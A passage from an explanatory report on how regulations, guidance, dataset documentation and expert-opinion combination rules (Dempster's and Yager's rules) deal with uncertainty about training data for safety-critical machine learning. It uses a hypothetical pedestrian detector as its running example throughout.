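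The duty to identify gaps is partly circular. A gap prevents compliance if it leaves the data insufficiently representative, so the provider has to decide what is sufficient before deciding what to report. The duty also covers only gaps that someone has found. If one provider searched 3,000 random scenes and another searched 6 million, both could report that they found no relevant gap, although the second search gives a bound 2,000 times tighter. Article 10 does not expressly require either to report the size of its search.

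An authority might still get this information through the technical documentation. Article 11 requires providers to draw it up before selling the system, keep it up to date, and give national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that governments authorise to assess products) what they need to judge compliance. Annex IV lists the minimum content, which includes the datasets' origin, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected them, and how they were labelled. Smaller companies may provide this content in a simplified form. A strict assessor could argue that judging whether data is "sufficiently representative" requires knowing how the provider searched for gaps, while a lenient one could accept a general description.

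Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, receive separate instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must state the accuracy a deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must cover performance for specific groups of people and information about the training data only "when appropriate".

The Act requires providers to reduce residual risk until they can judge it acceptable. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Providers can therefore include doubt about a dataset in the assessment only by first converting it into a probability of harm, and Article 10 gives no method for doing so.

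### When the Act applies, and to whom

Article 10 did not yet bind anyone at the end of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The recitals, which explain the law's reasons, attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' note from November, points out that the new dates are fixed, so they would not change if the standards were delayed further.

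Products already on sale get a longer exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A medical device with a poorly documented dataset could therefore stay on the market for years. It is unclear from the recital whether retraining on better data counts as a significant change. If it does, a company that retrains to fill a gap in its data would have to meet the new requirements, while one that leaves the gap would not.

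The 2028 date does not bring the pedestrian detector under Article 10. Section B of Annex I lists product laws that include the EU's approval rules for motor vehicles and its aviation safety law. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products covered by these laws, and Article 10 is not one of them. The Digital Omnibus states that the laws will "in due course" take up requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, but it gives no date. EASA's consultation is a step in that direction for aircraft. Until vehicle law adopts such requirements, a developer of emergency braking has no duty under the AI Act to show that its data are representative.

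The Act will apply more directly to medical devices, which belong to the first group, but possibly not in full. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already protects people equally well, and in those cases it may limit duties such as those in Article 10.

### What an integrator learns about a bought-in model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to publish a summary of the content used to train them, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, another legal summary, adds that models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. It also lists a duty to give information to downstream providers, the companies that build products on these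 models.

These rules could help an integrator whose labelling tool runs on a foundation model, because the summary may show that the model was trained mainly on web photographs and hardly at all on images from car cameras. The summary would not show how many of those photographs include a wheelchair, or how many are wrongly labelled. A backbone that only turns images into features may not count as a general-purpose model, and the integrator would then have only its contract to rely on.

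### Guidance that requires residual doubt on paper

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* comes closer to what Salay and Czarnecki wanted. The club, a professional network of engineers, researchers and regulators, released version 4.0 of the guidance in February 2026. It covers all safety-related data, from railway signal layouts to medical training images, and is meant for developers, independent safety auditors, regulators and operators, among others. The guidance is voluntary, and an official standard that sets its own data objectives takes precedence unless the regulator or the party responsible for safety agrees otherwise.

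The guidance lists properties that data may need, such as completeness, accuracy and fidelity (how well the data match the real thing). A recent addition is explainability, which means someone can meaningfully explain the data to the people who need to understand them. The guidance gives machine-learning training data as an example of where this matters.

Developers who claim to follow the guidance must show evidence for each mandatory objective. Several objectives deal with what is absent or uncertain:

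- At the start, developers plan for missing, hidden and obscured data that might affect safety.
- During verification, they assess the impact of missing data, and they identify and justify any data requirement that they met only partly or not at all.
- They consider measures that would keep the system safe despite unknowns in the data.
- They document the residual risks of not having fully followed the principles, typically in the safety case, for which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer a method specific to machine learning.

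For the detector, these objectives would require the developer to ask who might be missing from the frames. If the developer needed "at least 2,000 frames of wheelchair users in low light", for example, and had only 300, it would have to record that requirement as unmet. An assessor could then see the shortfall and the developer's reason for accepting it.

The guidance also requires confidence in proportion to the data's contribution to risk. Developers assign data safety assurance levels to parts of the system, and a higher level calls for more rigorous evidence. The level does not express how sure developers are once they have gathered that evidence, so two teams at the same level could finish with very different amounts of doubt. However, the guidance does require developers to record what they failed to show.

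### Advice to the United States

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is a report by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It has no legal force. The committee found that existing government measures cannot by themselves meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems, and that new standards, regulations and testing methods are needed. It expected much from ISO/IEC TS 22440, then still a draft specification for AI in functional safety across industries.

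The National Academies committee gives nearly the same practical advice as Salay and Czarnecki, although it writes that training data specify a machine-learning component, which sounds like the opposite of their view. It wants developers to state requirements for data collection and data quality, and it lists the need for better tools for doing so as the first research gap. It proposes combining an analysis of how the collected data vary with an analysis of the operational domain, because either alone can miss a source of variation. Two other research gaps concern representing and calibrating the uncertainty of predictions. Under data requirements, the committee also discusses doubt about whether the dataset itself is good enough, but it doesn't propose a way to express that doubt.

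According to the report, the US aviation regulator usually joins early in the development of a safety system, whereas the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, more often engages near the end. For the detector, that would be after the developer had paid for a million frames and trained on them. The committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate safety before wide use, instead of regulators investigating after accidents. It suggests something like a driving test in varied light and weather, with scenarios that experts regularly update and randomise so that companies cannot design for the test. Such a test could reveal that the car fails to brake for a wheelchair user at dusk, but only if it includes that scenario.

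The committee also wants the public to know which data sources developers used. The other instruments mostly leave out the public. However, a list of sources would not show what those sources lack.

### Where "representative" comes without a degree of confidence

The table compares the instruments that require or recommend representative or complete data.

| Instrument | Requirement for the data | Closest it comes to a statement of doubt | Main readers | Status |
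|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salay and Czarnecki's proposal | "Adequately representative", with more examples of risky inputs | Quantified dataset uncertainty, with no unit or threshold | Readers of the safety case | Proposal from 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | "Sufficiently representative" | Identified gaps that prevent compliance, and written assumptions | Authorities and notified bodies | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028, and not directly to cars or aircraft |
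| EASA concept paper | Complete and representative | A decision on whether residual risk needs further protection | EASA | Guidance from 2024, with a regulatory proposal in 2025 |
| FDA draft guidance | Representative of the intended patients | Confidence intervals for test results | FDA reviewers | Non-binding draft from January 2025 |
| Safety-Critical Systems Club | Complete, accurate and true to the real thing, as the use requires | Unmet requirements and residual risks, with no scale for confidence | Developers, auditors, regulators and operators | Voluntary, version 4.0 of February 2026 |

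## Do datasheets and other explanations make data uncertainty understood?

The Safety-Critical Systems Club advises developers to record what they could not show about their data. This record is useful only if the developer writes it honestly and the reader understands it. Researchers have designed several standard documents for describing datasets, and a few have studied what happens when people write and read them.

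### What the documents ask for

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet has seven groups of questions, on the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) puts the total at more than fifty questions. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers. They want creators to read them before collecting any data, so that the questions can still change the plan, and they oppose automating the answers because they want creators to reflect as they answer.

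One question is whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set, whether it is representative of that set, and how the creators verified this. The larger set need not be the operational domain. If the pedestrian detector's developer drew its million frames at random from everything its test cars recorded, it can truthfully say the dataset is representative, even if no car drove after five o'clock. A careful developer could mention the missing hours under "uses", in answer to a question about whether anything about the data might affect future uses.

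*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a shorter document, developed at Google over two years with 12 teams working on 22 datasets. The template covers 31 themes, with questions on each at up to three depths. For example, an overview question could be whether the dataset includes wheelchair users. A more detailed question could be how many frames show them and whether the developer filmed them on purpose, and the deepest could be why the developer included or omitted them and how that affects the dataset's use. Teams found the overview questions easiest, but the answers were of little use to readers. The deepest questions were hardest because people had to put unwritten knowledge into words, but they helped readers to assess risk.

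The documents for certified systems contain requirements instead of questions. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2021), from a working group with members from the French railway SNCF and the companies Safran, Thales and Continental, gives 44 recommendations. Developers must define the variables of the operational domain, trace the training and test data to it, and represent each situation sufficiently. Test data must contain operating conditions in the proportions the system will meet. Experts must check labels on a representative subset and report ambiguous cases in the labelling instructions. An appendix applies the recommendations to railway signals and lists conditions including heat haze, graffiti, birds and plastic bags.

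*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) combines the general standard with a requirement specification for each dataset and a plan for verifying that the dataset meets it. It also explains why existing aviation rules for data are not enough. For a navigation database, completeness can mean "all runways and taxiways" in a country, which an inspector can check. But the possible images of a railway signal are usually infinite, so developers have to replace strict completeness with a statistical criterion.

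The last of the 44 recommendations supplies a statistical formula. If a model errs on a share p̂ₙ of n test examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate p satisfies

$$p \le \hat p_n + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat p_n}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Suppose the detector errs on 2% of 10,000 test frames. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0200 + 0.0035 + 0.0006, or about 2.4%. This holds only if the test frames are independent and come from the conditions in which the car will operate. Even then, the bound limits only the average error rate. If one frame in two million shows a wheelchair user at dusk, the 10,000 frames will almost certainly contain none, and a detector that misses every such person would still satisfy the bound. Cappi and colleagues call their recommendations partial and write that representativeness needs more investigation.

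An international group called STANDING Together published 29 consensus recommendations in late 2024 for people who document or use health datasets. The aim is for documenters to be open about a dataset's limitations, and for users to check how those limitations affect different groups of patients.

### One dataset, described twice

The table answers three of Gebru and colleagues' questions, slightly shortened, for the hypothetical pedestrian dataset.

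| Question | Vague answer | Answer with the doubt stated |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sample representative, and how did you verify this? | The frames cover a wide range of city streets, weather and light. | Reviewers looked at one random scene from each of 3,000 drives and found no wheelchair user. Wheelchair users therefore probably appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the scenes that the test cars recorded (95% confidence). We do not know how often they appear after dark, because the cars drove mainly from nine to five in summer, or how many the reviewers overlooked. |
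| Are there any errors or sources of noise? | Labels may contain some noise. | A second team searched 1,000 random frames containing 800 labelled pedestrians and found 40 more without a label, about 5% of the 840. We do not know the rate at dusk. Both teams used the same instructions, so this check would not reveal errors in the instructions. |
| Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used? | N/A | Do not use it to show that the brake reacts to wheelchair users. We required 2,000 low-light frames of them and have found none. |

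Both versions could describe the same million frames, and nothing in the vague one is strictly false except perhaps the "N/A". An engineer can use the detailed version to decide what to film next, and a safety assessor can challenge details in it, such as the driving hours.

The detailed version also takes more work, since somebody has to inspect 3,000 scenes and relabel 1,000 frames first. A datasheet reports such checks but does not replace them. Gebru and colleagues state that they do not intend datasheets as proof of a dataset's composition, and they warn that the contents may expose an organisation to legal risk. A carmaker's lawyers might well prefer the vague column, because after a crash the detailed one would show that the company knew about the gap.

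### How people fill in the documents

Dataset documentation is well known among researchers. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that the papers on datasheets and on model cards, a similar document for trained models, have more than 2,000 citations each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to admit training datasets to their registries only if they have datasheets. Citation counts and registry rules do not show how thoroughly people complete the documentation.

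Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the cards of the most downloaded datasets, the section on considerations for using the data, where biases and limitations should be described, made up only 2.1% of the text. The description and structure of the dataset took up about 70%.

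These figures measure effort better than quality, because a short section can be informative and a long one vague. Hugging Face also hosts public datasets, whereas a carmaker would normally keep its frames inside the company. Still, the 2.1% suggests that authors write least about the subject that matters most to an assessor.

The Google study gives some reasons. Authors often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, and carried over answers that were wrong for the new dataset. Some deleted questions they considered irrelevant. When they were unsure of an answer, they wrote "N/A", so a reader cannot tell whether the question does not apply, nobody looked, or somebody looked and could not decide. Participants said that such "known unknowns" mattered as much to their decisions as known facts about the data.

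Teams that wrote several cards developed more precise words for uncertainty. Writing the card felt like much more work when teams left it until the dataset was finished. For one language dataset, the card took about 20 hours and led the team to reconsider decisions about the data, which lengthened the project. Gebru and colleagues moved the legal and ethical questions into the sections on each stage of the work after finding that product teams tended to skip them when they were in a separate section.

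The length of datasheets is another obstacle. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for three popular datasets, but concludes that this approach does not scale to a larger collection with limited resources, and uses shorter "data briefs" for the rest. A developer with one safety-critical dataset has more reason to answer all the questions, because doing so takes little effort compared with collecting a million frames.

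### What readers notice

In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and a machine-learning task to solve with it. Eleven of them also received a datasheet. All participants thought aloud while they worked. Those with a datasheet consulted it, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others.

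This is the most direct evidence that a datasheet changes what engineers notice. However, it comes from a small group and one dataset, and the problems were ethical, so it does not show whether engineers would notice that a dataset has too few dusk scenes. A datasheet also cannot alert readers to missing wheelchair users unless its author has thought of them or the reader knows the intended use well enough to notice the omission.

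Noticing a gap in the data is also easier than judging whether it is acceptable. One card in the Google study described 100,000 boxes drawn around people in 30,000 photographs, with labels for each person's apparent age. The card listed nearly 40% of the age labels as "unknown", and the reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable. After further discussion, the team concluded that such rates were fairly typical for this kind of data. They attributed the rate to small boxes, since 30% of the boxes covered less than 1% of the image, and added a section on box sizes to the card.

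Even if every tiny box had an unknown age, the explanation would account for at most 30 of the nearly 40 percentage points. Stating the 40% figure prompted a useful conversation, but the reviewers needed a comparison with similar datasets and a reason for the missing labels to interpret it. An assessor who read in the sample entry that 5% of pedestrians are unlabelled would likewise want to know whether 5% is normal and whether the missing pedestrians are mostly distant ones.

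Pushkarna and colleagues later had reviewers rate each card on accountability, usefulness, quality, consequences of use, and risk, and give evidence for every rating. Reviewers found it easier to give feedback that authors could act on. This finding is qualitative and comes from the cards' designers, who write that measuring the cards' true value would require much wider use.

### How people react to stated uncertainty

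Developers may fear that readers will trust them less if they admit doubt. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a numerical or verbal statement of uncertainty. Those who saw such a statement perceived the fact as more uncertain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was verbal.

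For a datasheet, this favours "about 5% of pedestrians had no label" over "labels may contain some noise". However, the experiments measured trust among members of the public. A small loss of trust is a good result for a newspaper, but an assessor's confidence should fall further the more serious the doubt about the data. The experiments did not test whether readers adjust their confidence by the right amount.

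Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) came closer to that question in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* by asking whether people trust better models more. They analysed 196 responses from German speakers recruited through an online survey platform. Participants imagined choosing software to recognise handwritten digits, and all of them compared two models by accuracy. One model scored 99% on one set of examples but only 80% on another, which suggests that it had memorised its training data. The other scored 95% and 90%. Participants trusted the more consistent model more, as the researchers had expected.

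The 100 people in the visual group then compared two models with equal accuracy, using a map for each. The map showed every image as a point, coloured by whether the model was certain or uncertain about it, with some example images alongside. The group placed more trust in the model with fewer uncertain points. Compared with the 96 people who saw only figures, the visual group was not significantly more satisfied with the explanation (p = 0.248) or more trusting of it (p = 0.933). Newen and colleagues describe the visual group's greater mistrust as statistically significant, but the p-value of 0.070 is above their threshold of 0.05.

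The experiment cannot separate two reasons for preferring one map. The models differed both in the number of uncertain points and in whether the uncertainty made sense, since one model was uncertain about badly written digits and the other did the opposite. Of 85 answers about what had decided people's view, 36 named the number of uncertain points and 29 named the labels on individual images.

Counting uncertain points would be a poor way to judge the pedestrian detector, because five networks that agree on a wrong answer produce hardly any. Counting the gaps listed in a datasheet could mislead readers in a similar way, since a developer who searched hard and listed ten may look worse than one who searched little and listed none. Newen and colleagues' results do not prove this, because the participants were laypeople judging a model's uncertainty, and the researchers were testing a map that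 two of them had designed. The results do give assessors a reason to ask, before counting the gaps, how the developer searched for them.

### Explanation methods as safety evidence

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) examines what explanation methods can add to a safety case. Its example is a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to reinsert it urgently, and leaving it in too long raises the risk of complications such as pneumonia.

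The researchers used three kinds of explanation:

- Influential examples are the training cases that training data attribution picks out. The team was unsure whether to train on patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours, so it trained one network with them and one without. For a test patient on whom the networks disagreed, the one trained without them was right. Three of these patients were among the 15 training examples that most harmed the other network's prediction, and the team left the whole group out.
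- Feature importance showed that the network relied heavily on the patient's level of sedation and oxygen setting, and hardly at all on ethnicity, gender or age. Clinicians could compare this ranking with medical knowledge.
- Counterfactuals, here invented variants of a patient's record that would reverse the prediction, tested how easily the network changed its answer. For one patient, at least five measurements had to change.

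Influential examples help explain the data as well as the model, because developers can use them to find training cases that push predictions in the wrong direction. But much of the argument for excluding the group rests on one test patient. The exclusion may have removed misleading examples of "ready" patients, and it also removed the training cases in which taking the tube out had gone wrong. A datasheet for this system should record the exclusion, because a clinician might reasonably disagree with it.

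Jia and colleagues arranged their evidence in a partial safety argument. They at least partly supported claims about the choice of algorithm, the training and the validation. They left two claims undeveloped because their paper did not cover those topics in detail. The first is that the software implements the model correctly and reliably, and the second is that the data are correctly formatted, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant. Yet they write that explaining how data meet these criteria "can be at least as important as explaining the ML model itself".

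They conclude that explanation methods are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". An explanation that approximates a complex model must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one could replace the model. It also describes what the model does but doesn't establish that the model should do it, so a clinician still has to judge. Researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods, and a medical system will often need clinical trials too. For the pedestrian detector, a heat map might show that the network recognises people by their legs and gait. That would support a claim about people on foot and might make an engineer worry about wheelchair users, but it would not show how often the detector misses wheelchair users.

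Two papers propose putting explanations into official documents. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) suggests adding the output of explanation methods to the hazard logs and safety cases that England's National Health Service already requires. A ranking of important inputs, for example, could reveal an imbalance in the data early. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) proposes that institutions explain their systems by reporting how much each category of data contributed to training, within limits set by regulators. Such a report could show that dusk frames were scarce, but it would miss any group that had no defined category. Both proposals are conceptual, and Gigiu illustrates his with a simulated sepsis warning system.

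### Assessors and regulators as readers

None of the experiments described here tested safety assessors or regulators. Boyd studied people working on a machine-learning task, van der Bles and colleagues studied the public, and Newen and colleagues studied users of a survey platform. Jia and colleagues list regulators among the people interested in explanations but did not test how regulators respond. The closest case is Google's internal reviewers, who had to judge a dataset from its card and could not say whether having 40% of ages unknown was acceptable.

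It is therefore uncertain whether a datasheet like the detailed one above would improve an assessor's decisions. Researchers could test this by giving assessors either the vague or the detailed version for several datasets with known gaps, and comparing the assessors' confidence with how well detectors trained on those datasets perform. If the detailed version helps, assessors who read it should be less confident about the detectors that fail, and no less confident about those that work.

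## How can experts' differing confidence in a dataset be combined?

Several people usually have to agree that a dataset is good enough before training starts, and they may read the same documentation differently. Suppose two experts assess the pedestrian dataset. Expert A manages the annotation, has rechecked the labels, and thinks the data are fit for training. Expert B, a road-safety engineer, has read that reviewers found no wheelchair users in the data and thinks they are unfit. Somebody has to combine these two opinions into a decision.

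In *Are We Training with The Right Data?*, Dey and Lee propose combining such opinions with Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. Their example is also training data for pedestrian detection, and they want stakeholders with different expertise to pool their beliefs about the arguments and evidence for a dataset's quality. They replace the theory's standard combination rule with a modified one called Yager's rule, and the two rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same dataset.

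### Belief mass, belief and plausibility

*Data classification using the Dempster-Shafer method* (2014) traces Dempster-Shafer theory to Arthur Dempster's work in the 1960s, which Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s. The theory suits problems where sources are only partly reliable and the evidence narrows the truth to a set of possibilities rather than to a single answer.

An expert who states an ordinary probability has to divide 1 between "fit" and "unfit". An answer of 0.5 could come from an expert who studied the frames and found the evidence evenly balanced, or from one who never opened the dataset. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the expert divides 1 among "fit", "unfit" and "fit or unfit", where the last means "not known". Each share is called a belief mass. An expert who never opened the dataset assigns the full mass of 1 to "fit or unfit". *Finding Academic Experts on a MultiSensor Approach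 using Shannon's Entropy* (2013), a study of how to identify researchers with expertise in a topic, describes this freedom to state a degree of uncertainty as the theory's main advantage.

Suppose expert A assigns a mass of 0.7 to "fit", 0.1 to "unfit" and 0.2 to "not known". The belief in a claim is the total mass on options that guarantee it, so A's belief in "fit" is 0.7. The plausibility of a claim is 1 minus the belief in its denial, so A's plausibility for "fit" is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The difference of 0.2 is the mass on "not known". Expert B assigns 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the same three options, so B's belief in "fit" is 0.2 and B's plausibility for "fit" is 0.4.

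The theory also separates weak support for a claim from evidence against it. Suppose two experts each notice one small sign that the dataset is fit, and each assigns 0.1 to "fit" and 0.9 to "not known". Their combined belief that it is fit is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, which is higher than either expert's alone. If each had instead stated a probability of 0.1 that the dataset is fit, the other 0.9 would count as evidence against it. Combining the two probabilities as independent evidence, starting from even odds, would give about 0.01.

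An expert can assign mass to any non-empty combination of the possible answers. Two answers have 3 such combinations and ten have 1,023, so the amount of computation grows quickly as answers are added. A fit-or-unfit question needs very little computation, and the main difficulty is how to treat disagreement between experts.

### Two rules and two verdicts

Both rules start by multiplying every mass from A by every mass from B. One interpretation is that A's evidence has a 0.7 chance of pointing to "fit", a 0.1 chance of pointing to "unfit", and a 0.2 chance of being worthless. If B's evidence is independent of A's, the chance of any pair of outcomes is the product of their separate chances.

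| | B: fit 0.2 | B: unfit 0.6 | B: not known 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fit 0.7 | 0.14 fit | 0.42 conflict | 0.14 fit |
| A: unfit 0.1 | 0.02 conflict | 0.06 unfit | 0.02 unfit |
| A: not known 0.2 | 0.04 fit | 0.12 unfit | 0.04 not known |

If one expert's evidence points to "fit" and the other's is worthless, the result is "fit". If one points to "fit" and the other to "unfit", the product counts as conflict. Adding up the cells gives 0.32 for "fit", 0.20 for "unfit", 0.04 for "not known" and 0.44 for conflict.

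Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest until it sums to 1 again. With f, d and u for the masses on "fit", "unfit" and "not known", the conflict K and the combined mass on "fit" are

$$K = f_A d_B + d_A f_B, \qquad f = \frac{f_A f_B + f_A u_B + u_A f_B}{1-K}.$$

Here that is 0.32 / 0.56, or about 0.57. The justification is that a dataset cannot be both fit and unfit, so one should rule out the contradictory outcomes and reason only from the rest.

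Yager's rule, from the computer scientist Ronald Yager, leaves the 0.32 and 0.20 unchanged and adds the conflict of 0.44 to "not known", raising it from 0.04 to 0.48. The reasoning is that when two sources contradict each other, at least one is wrong and nobody knows which.

| | Fit | Unfit | Not known | Belief to plausibility of "fit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
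| Expert B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Yager's rule | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.80 |
| Plain average | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

Dempster's rule reduces the mass on "not known" to 0.07, although each expert assigned it 0.20 and the two disagree. A company that starts training whenever the belief in "fit" exceeds 0.5 would start under Dempster's rule and wait under Yager's. The plain average also puts "fit" below 0.5, but two experts who both assigned 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 would produce the same average, so it does not show the disagreement.

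Yager's rule counts disagreement between experts as doubt, but does not separate it from doubt due to lack of knowledge. A safety assessor who sees only the total doubt of 0.48 cannot tell whether two informed experts contradict each other or two experts have hardly looked at the data. In the first case the experts should talk to each other, and in the second they should inspect more frames. The developer can make the distinction clear by reporting the conflict of 0.44 next to the combined masses.

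### Zadeh's counterexample

In the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, Lotfi Zadeh imagines two doctors examining a patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis to which both assign any mass, and the product of their masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the combined belief in a brain tumour is 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule leaves 0.0001 on the tumour and puts 0.9999 on "not known".

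Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the inputs are at fault. A mass of 0 on concussion, with nothing on "not known", means that the doctor considers concussion impossible. If both doctors were always right about what they ruled out, the tumour would be the only diagnosis left. Doctors can be wrong, and discounting allows for this by moving a fixed share of each expert's masses to "not known". After a discount of 10%, Dempster's rule gives about 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.01 to the tumour and 0.05 to "not known", which is a reasonable summary of what the doctors think.

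Discounting resolves this example, but somebody has to choose the discount. In a dataset review, the same fault in Dempster's rule can lead to an unsafe decision. Suppose a supplier's engineer assigns 1.0 to "fit", and a road-safety engineer assigns 0.01 to "fit" and 0.99 to "unfit". Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1 in "fit". Ten more road-safety engineers with the same opinion would not change the result, because each assigns some mass to "fit" and the supplier's engineer assigns none to anything else. Yager's rule gives 0.01 to "fit" and 0.99 to "not known". That result would stop the training, but it treats the road-safety engineer's strong warning as ignorance, because the combined mass on "unfit" is 0.

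### Experts who share evidence

Both rules multiply masses, which is justified only if the experts' evidence is independent. Suppose five experts read the same coverage report and, based on it alone, each assigns 0.4 to "fit" and 0.6 to "not known". None of them assigns anything to "unfit", so there is no conflict and the two rules agree. The combined mass on "not known" is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so the belief in "fit" rises from 0.4 to about 0.92, even though the five experts together have no more evidence than any one of them.

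Experts on a dataset are likely to share errors, because they often work for the same company, look at the same charts and follow the same labelling instructions. If the instructions exclude seated people, every expert who relies on them will make the same error about wheelchair users. Yager's rule does not protect against this, because it adds uncertainty only when the experts disagree.

Other rules allow for dependence. *Evidential combination of pedestrian detectors* (2014) combines more than 30 detectors on the Caltech benchmark, a set of street scenes, using a rule built on triangular norms. A triangular norm merges two numbers between 0 and 1, for example by multiplying them or taking the smaller one. For the five readers, multiplying the masses on "not known" gives 0.08, while taking the smallest leaves 0.6, so the belief in "fit" stays at 0.4 however many people read the report. Triangular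 norms between these two suit sources that partly overlap. For detectors, a researcher can choose a norm by testing on labelled images. For a panel of human experts there is seldom anything comparable to test against, so a developer would do better to record which evidence each expert used and count shared evidence once.

### The order of combination

Dempster's rule gives the same result whatever order the experts are combined in, but Yager's rule can give different results when it is applied to two experts at a time. Suppose expert C has independent evidence and assigns the same masses as A (0.7, 0.1 and 0.2).

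| Order under Yager's rule | Fit | Unfit | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, then C | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| A with C, then B | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| All three together | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.62 |

The three opinions are the same in every row, yet the belief in "fit" nearly halves if the sceptic's opinion is combined last. In the row where C comes last, the conflict between A and B has already been moved to "not known", and C's opinion then redistributes that mass as if nobody had objected. The usual remedy is to multiply all the experts' masses together first and move the conflict to "not known" only at the end.

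Yager's rule has a drawback when the panel is large. If ten independent experts each assign 0.7 to "fit", 0.1 to "unfit" and 0.2 to "not known", they agree closely that the dataset is probably fit. But because every expert leaves some mass on "unfit", the products contain a lot of conflict, and Yager's rule gives 0.35 for "fit" and 0.65 for "not known". Dempster's rule gives more than 0.9999 for "fit" from the same opinions. Neither result is a good summary, because Yager's rule treats ordinary caution as disagreement, and the near-certainty from Dempster's rule would be justified only if the experts really had ten separate bodies of evidence.

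An assessor who receives a combined figure needs to know which rule produced it, the order in which the experts' judgements were combined, and the masses each expert assigned. Researchers have proposed many other rules, and none is best in every situation.

### Where the masses come from

Few people can say directly that their belief mass on "fit" is 0.7. A developer can instead ask how sure the expert is of having enough evidence to judge, and how favourable that evidence is. If expert A is 80% sure and considers the evidence 87.5% favourable, the mass on "fit" is 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, the mass on "unfit" is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 is "not known". These questions are easier to answer, but the answers may still be inaccurate.

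Small changes in the answers can matter. If A moves 0.1 from "fit" to "not known", the combined belief in "fit" under Dempster's rule drops from 0.57 to 0.48, below the company's threshold of 0.5. Under Yager's rule it drops only from 0.32 to 0.30. Yager's result is more stable in this example, mainly because the rule does not divide by a small number.

Taking the masses from measurements raises a different problem. *Confidence Factors, Empiricism and the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1985) argues that any such theory of confidence needs an empirical interpretation, and suggests that users had extensively misinterpreted this one. Suppose two inspectors each check a random sample of labels and find 90% correct. If they enter 0.9 and 0.1 as their masses on "correct" and "wrong", Dempster's rule gives 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99. But the inspectors have learned only that about 90% of the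 labels are correct, and a larger sample would show the same. The rule treats each sample as separate evidence for a single yes/no claim, so it doesn't estimate the share of correct labels. To use it properly, each inspector would first have to convert the sample into a belief about a claim such as "at least 85% of the labels are correct". Subjective logic, a related calculus, offers a way to do this from counts.

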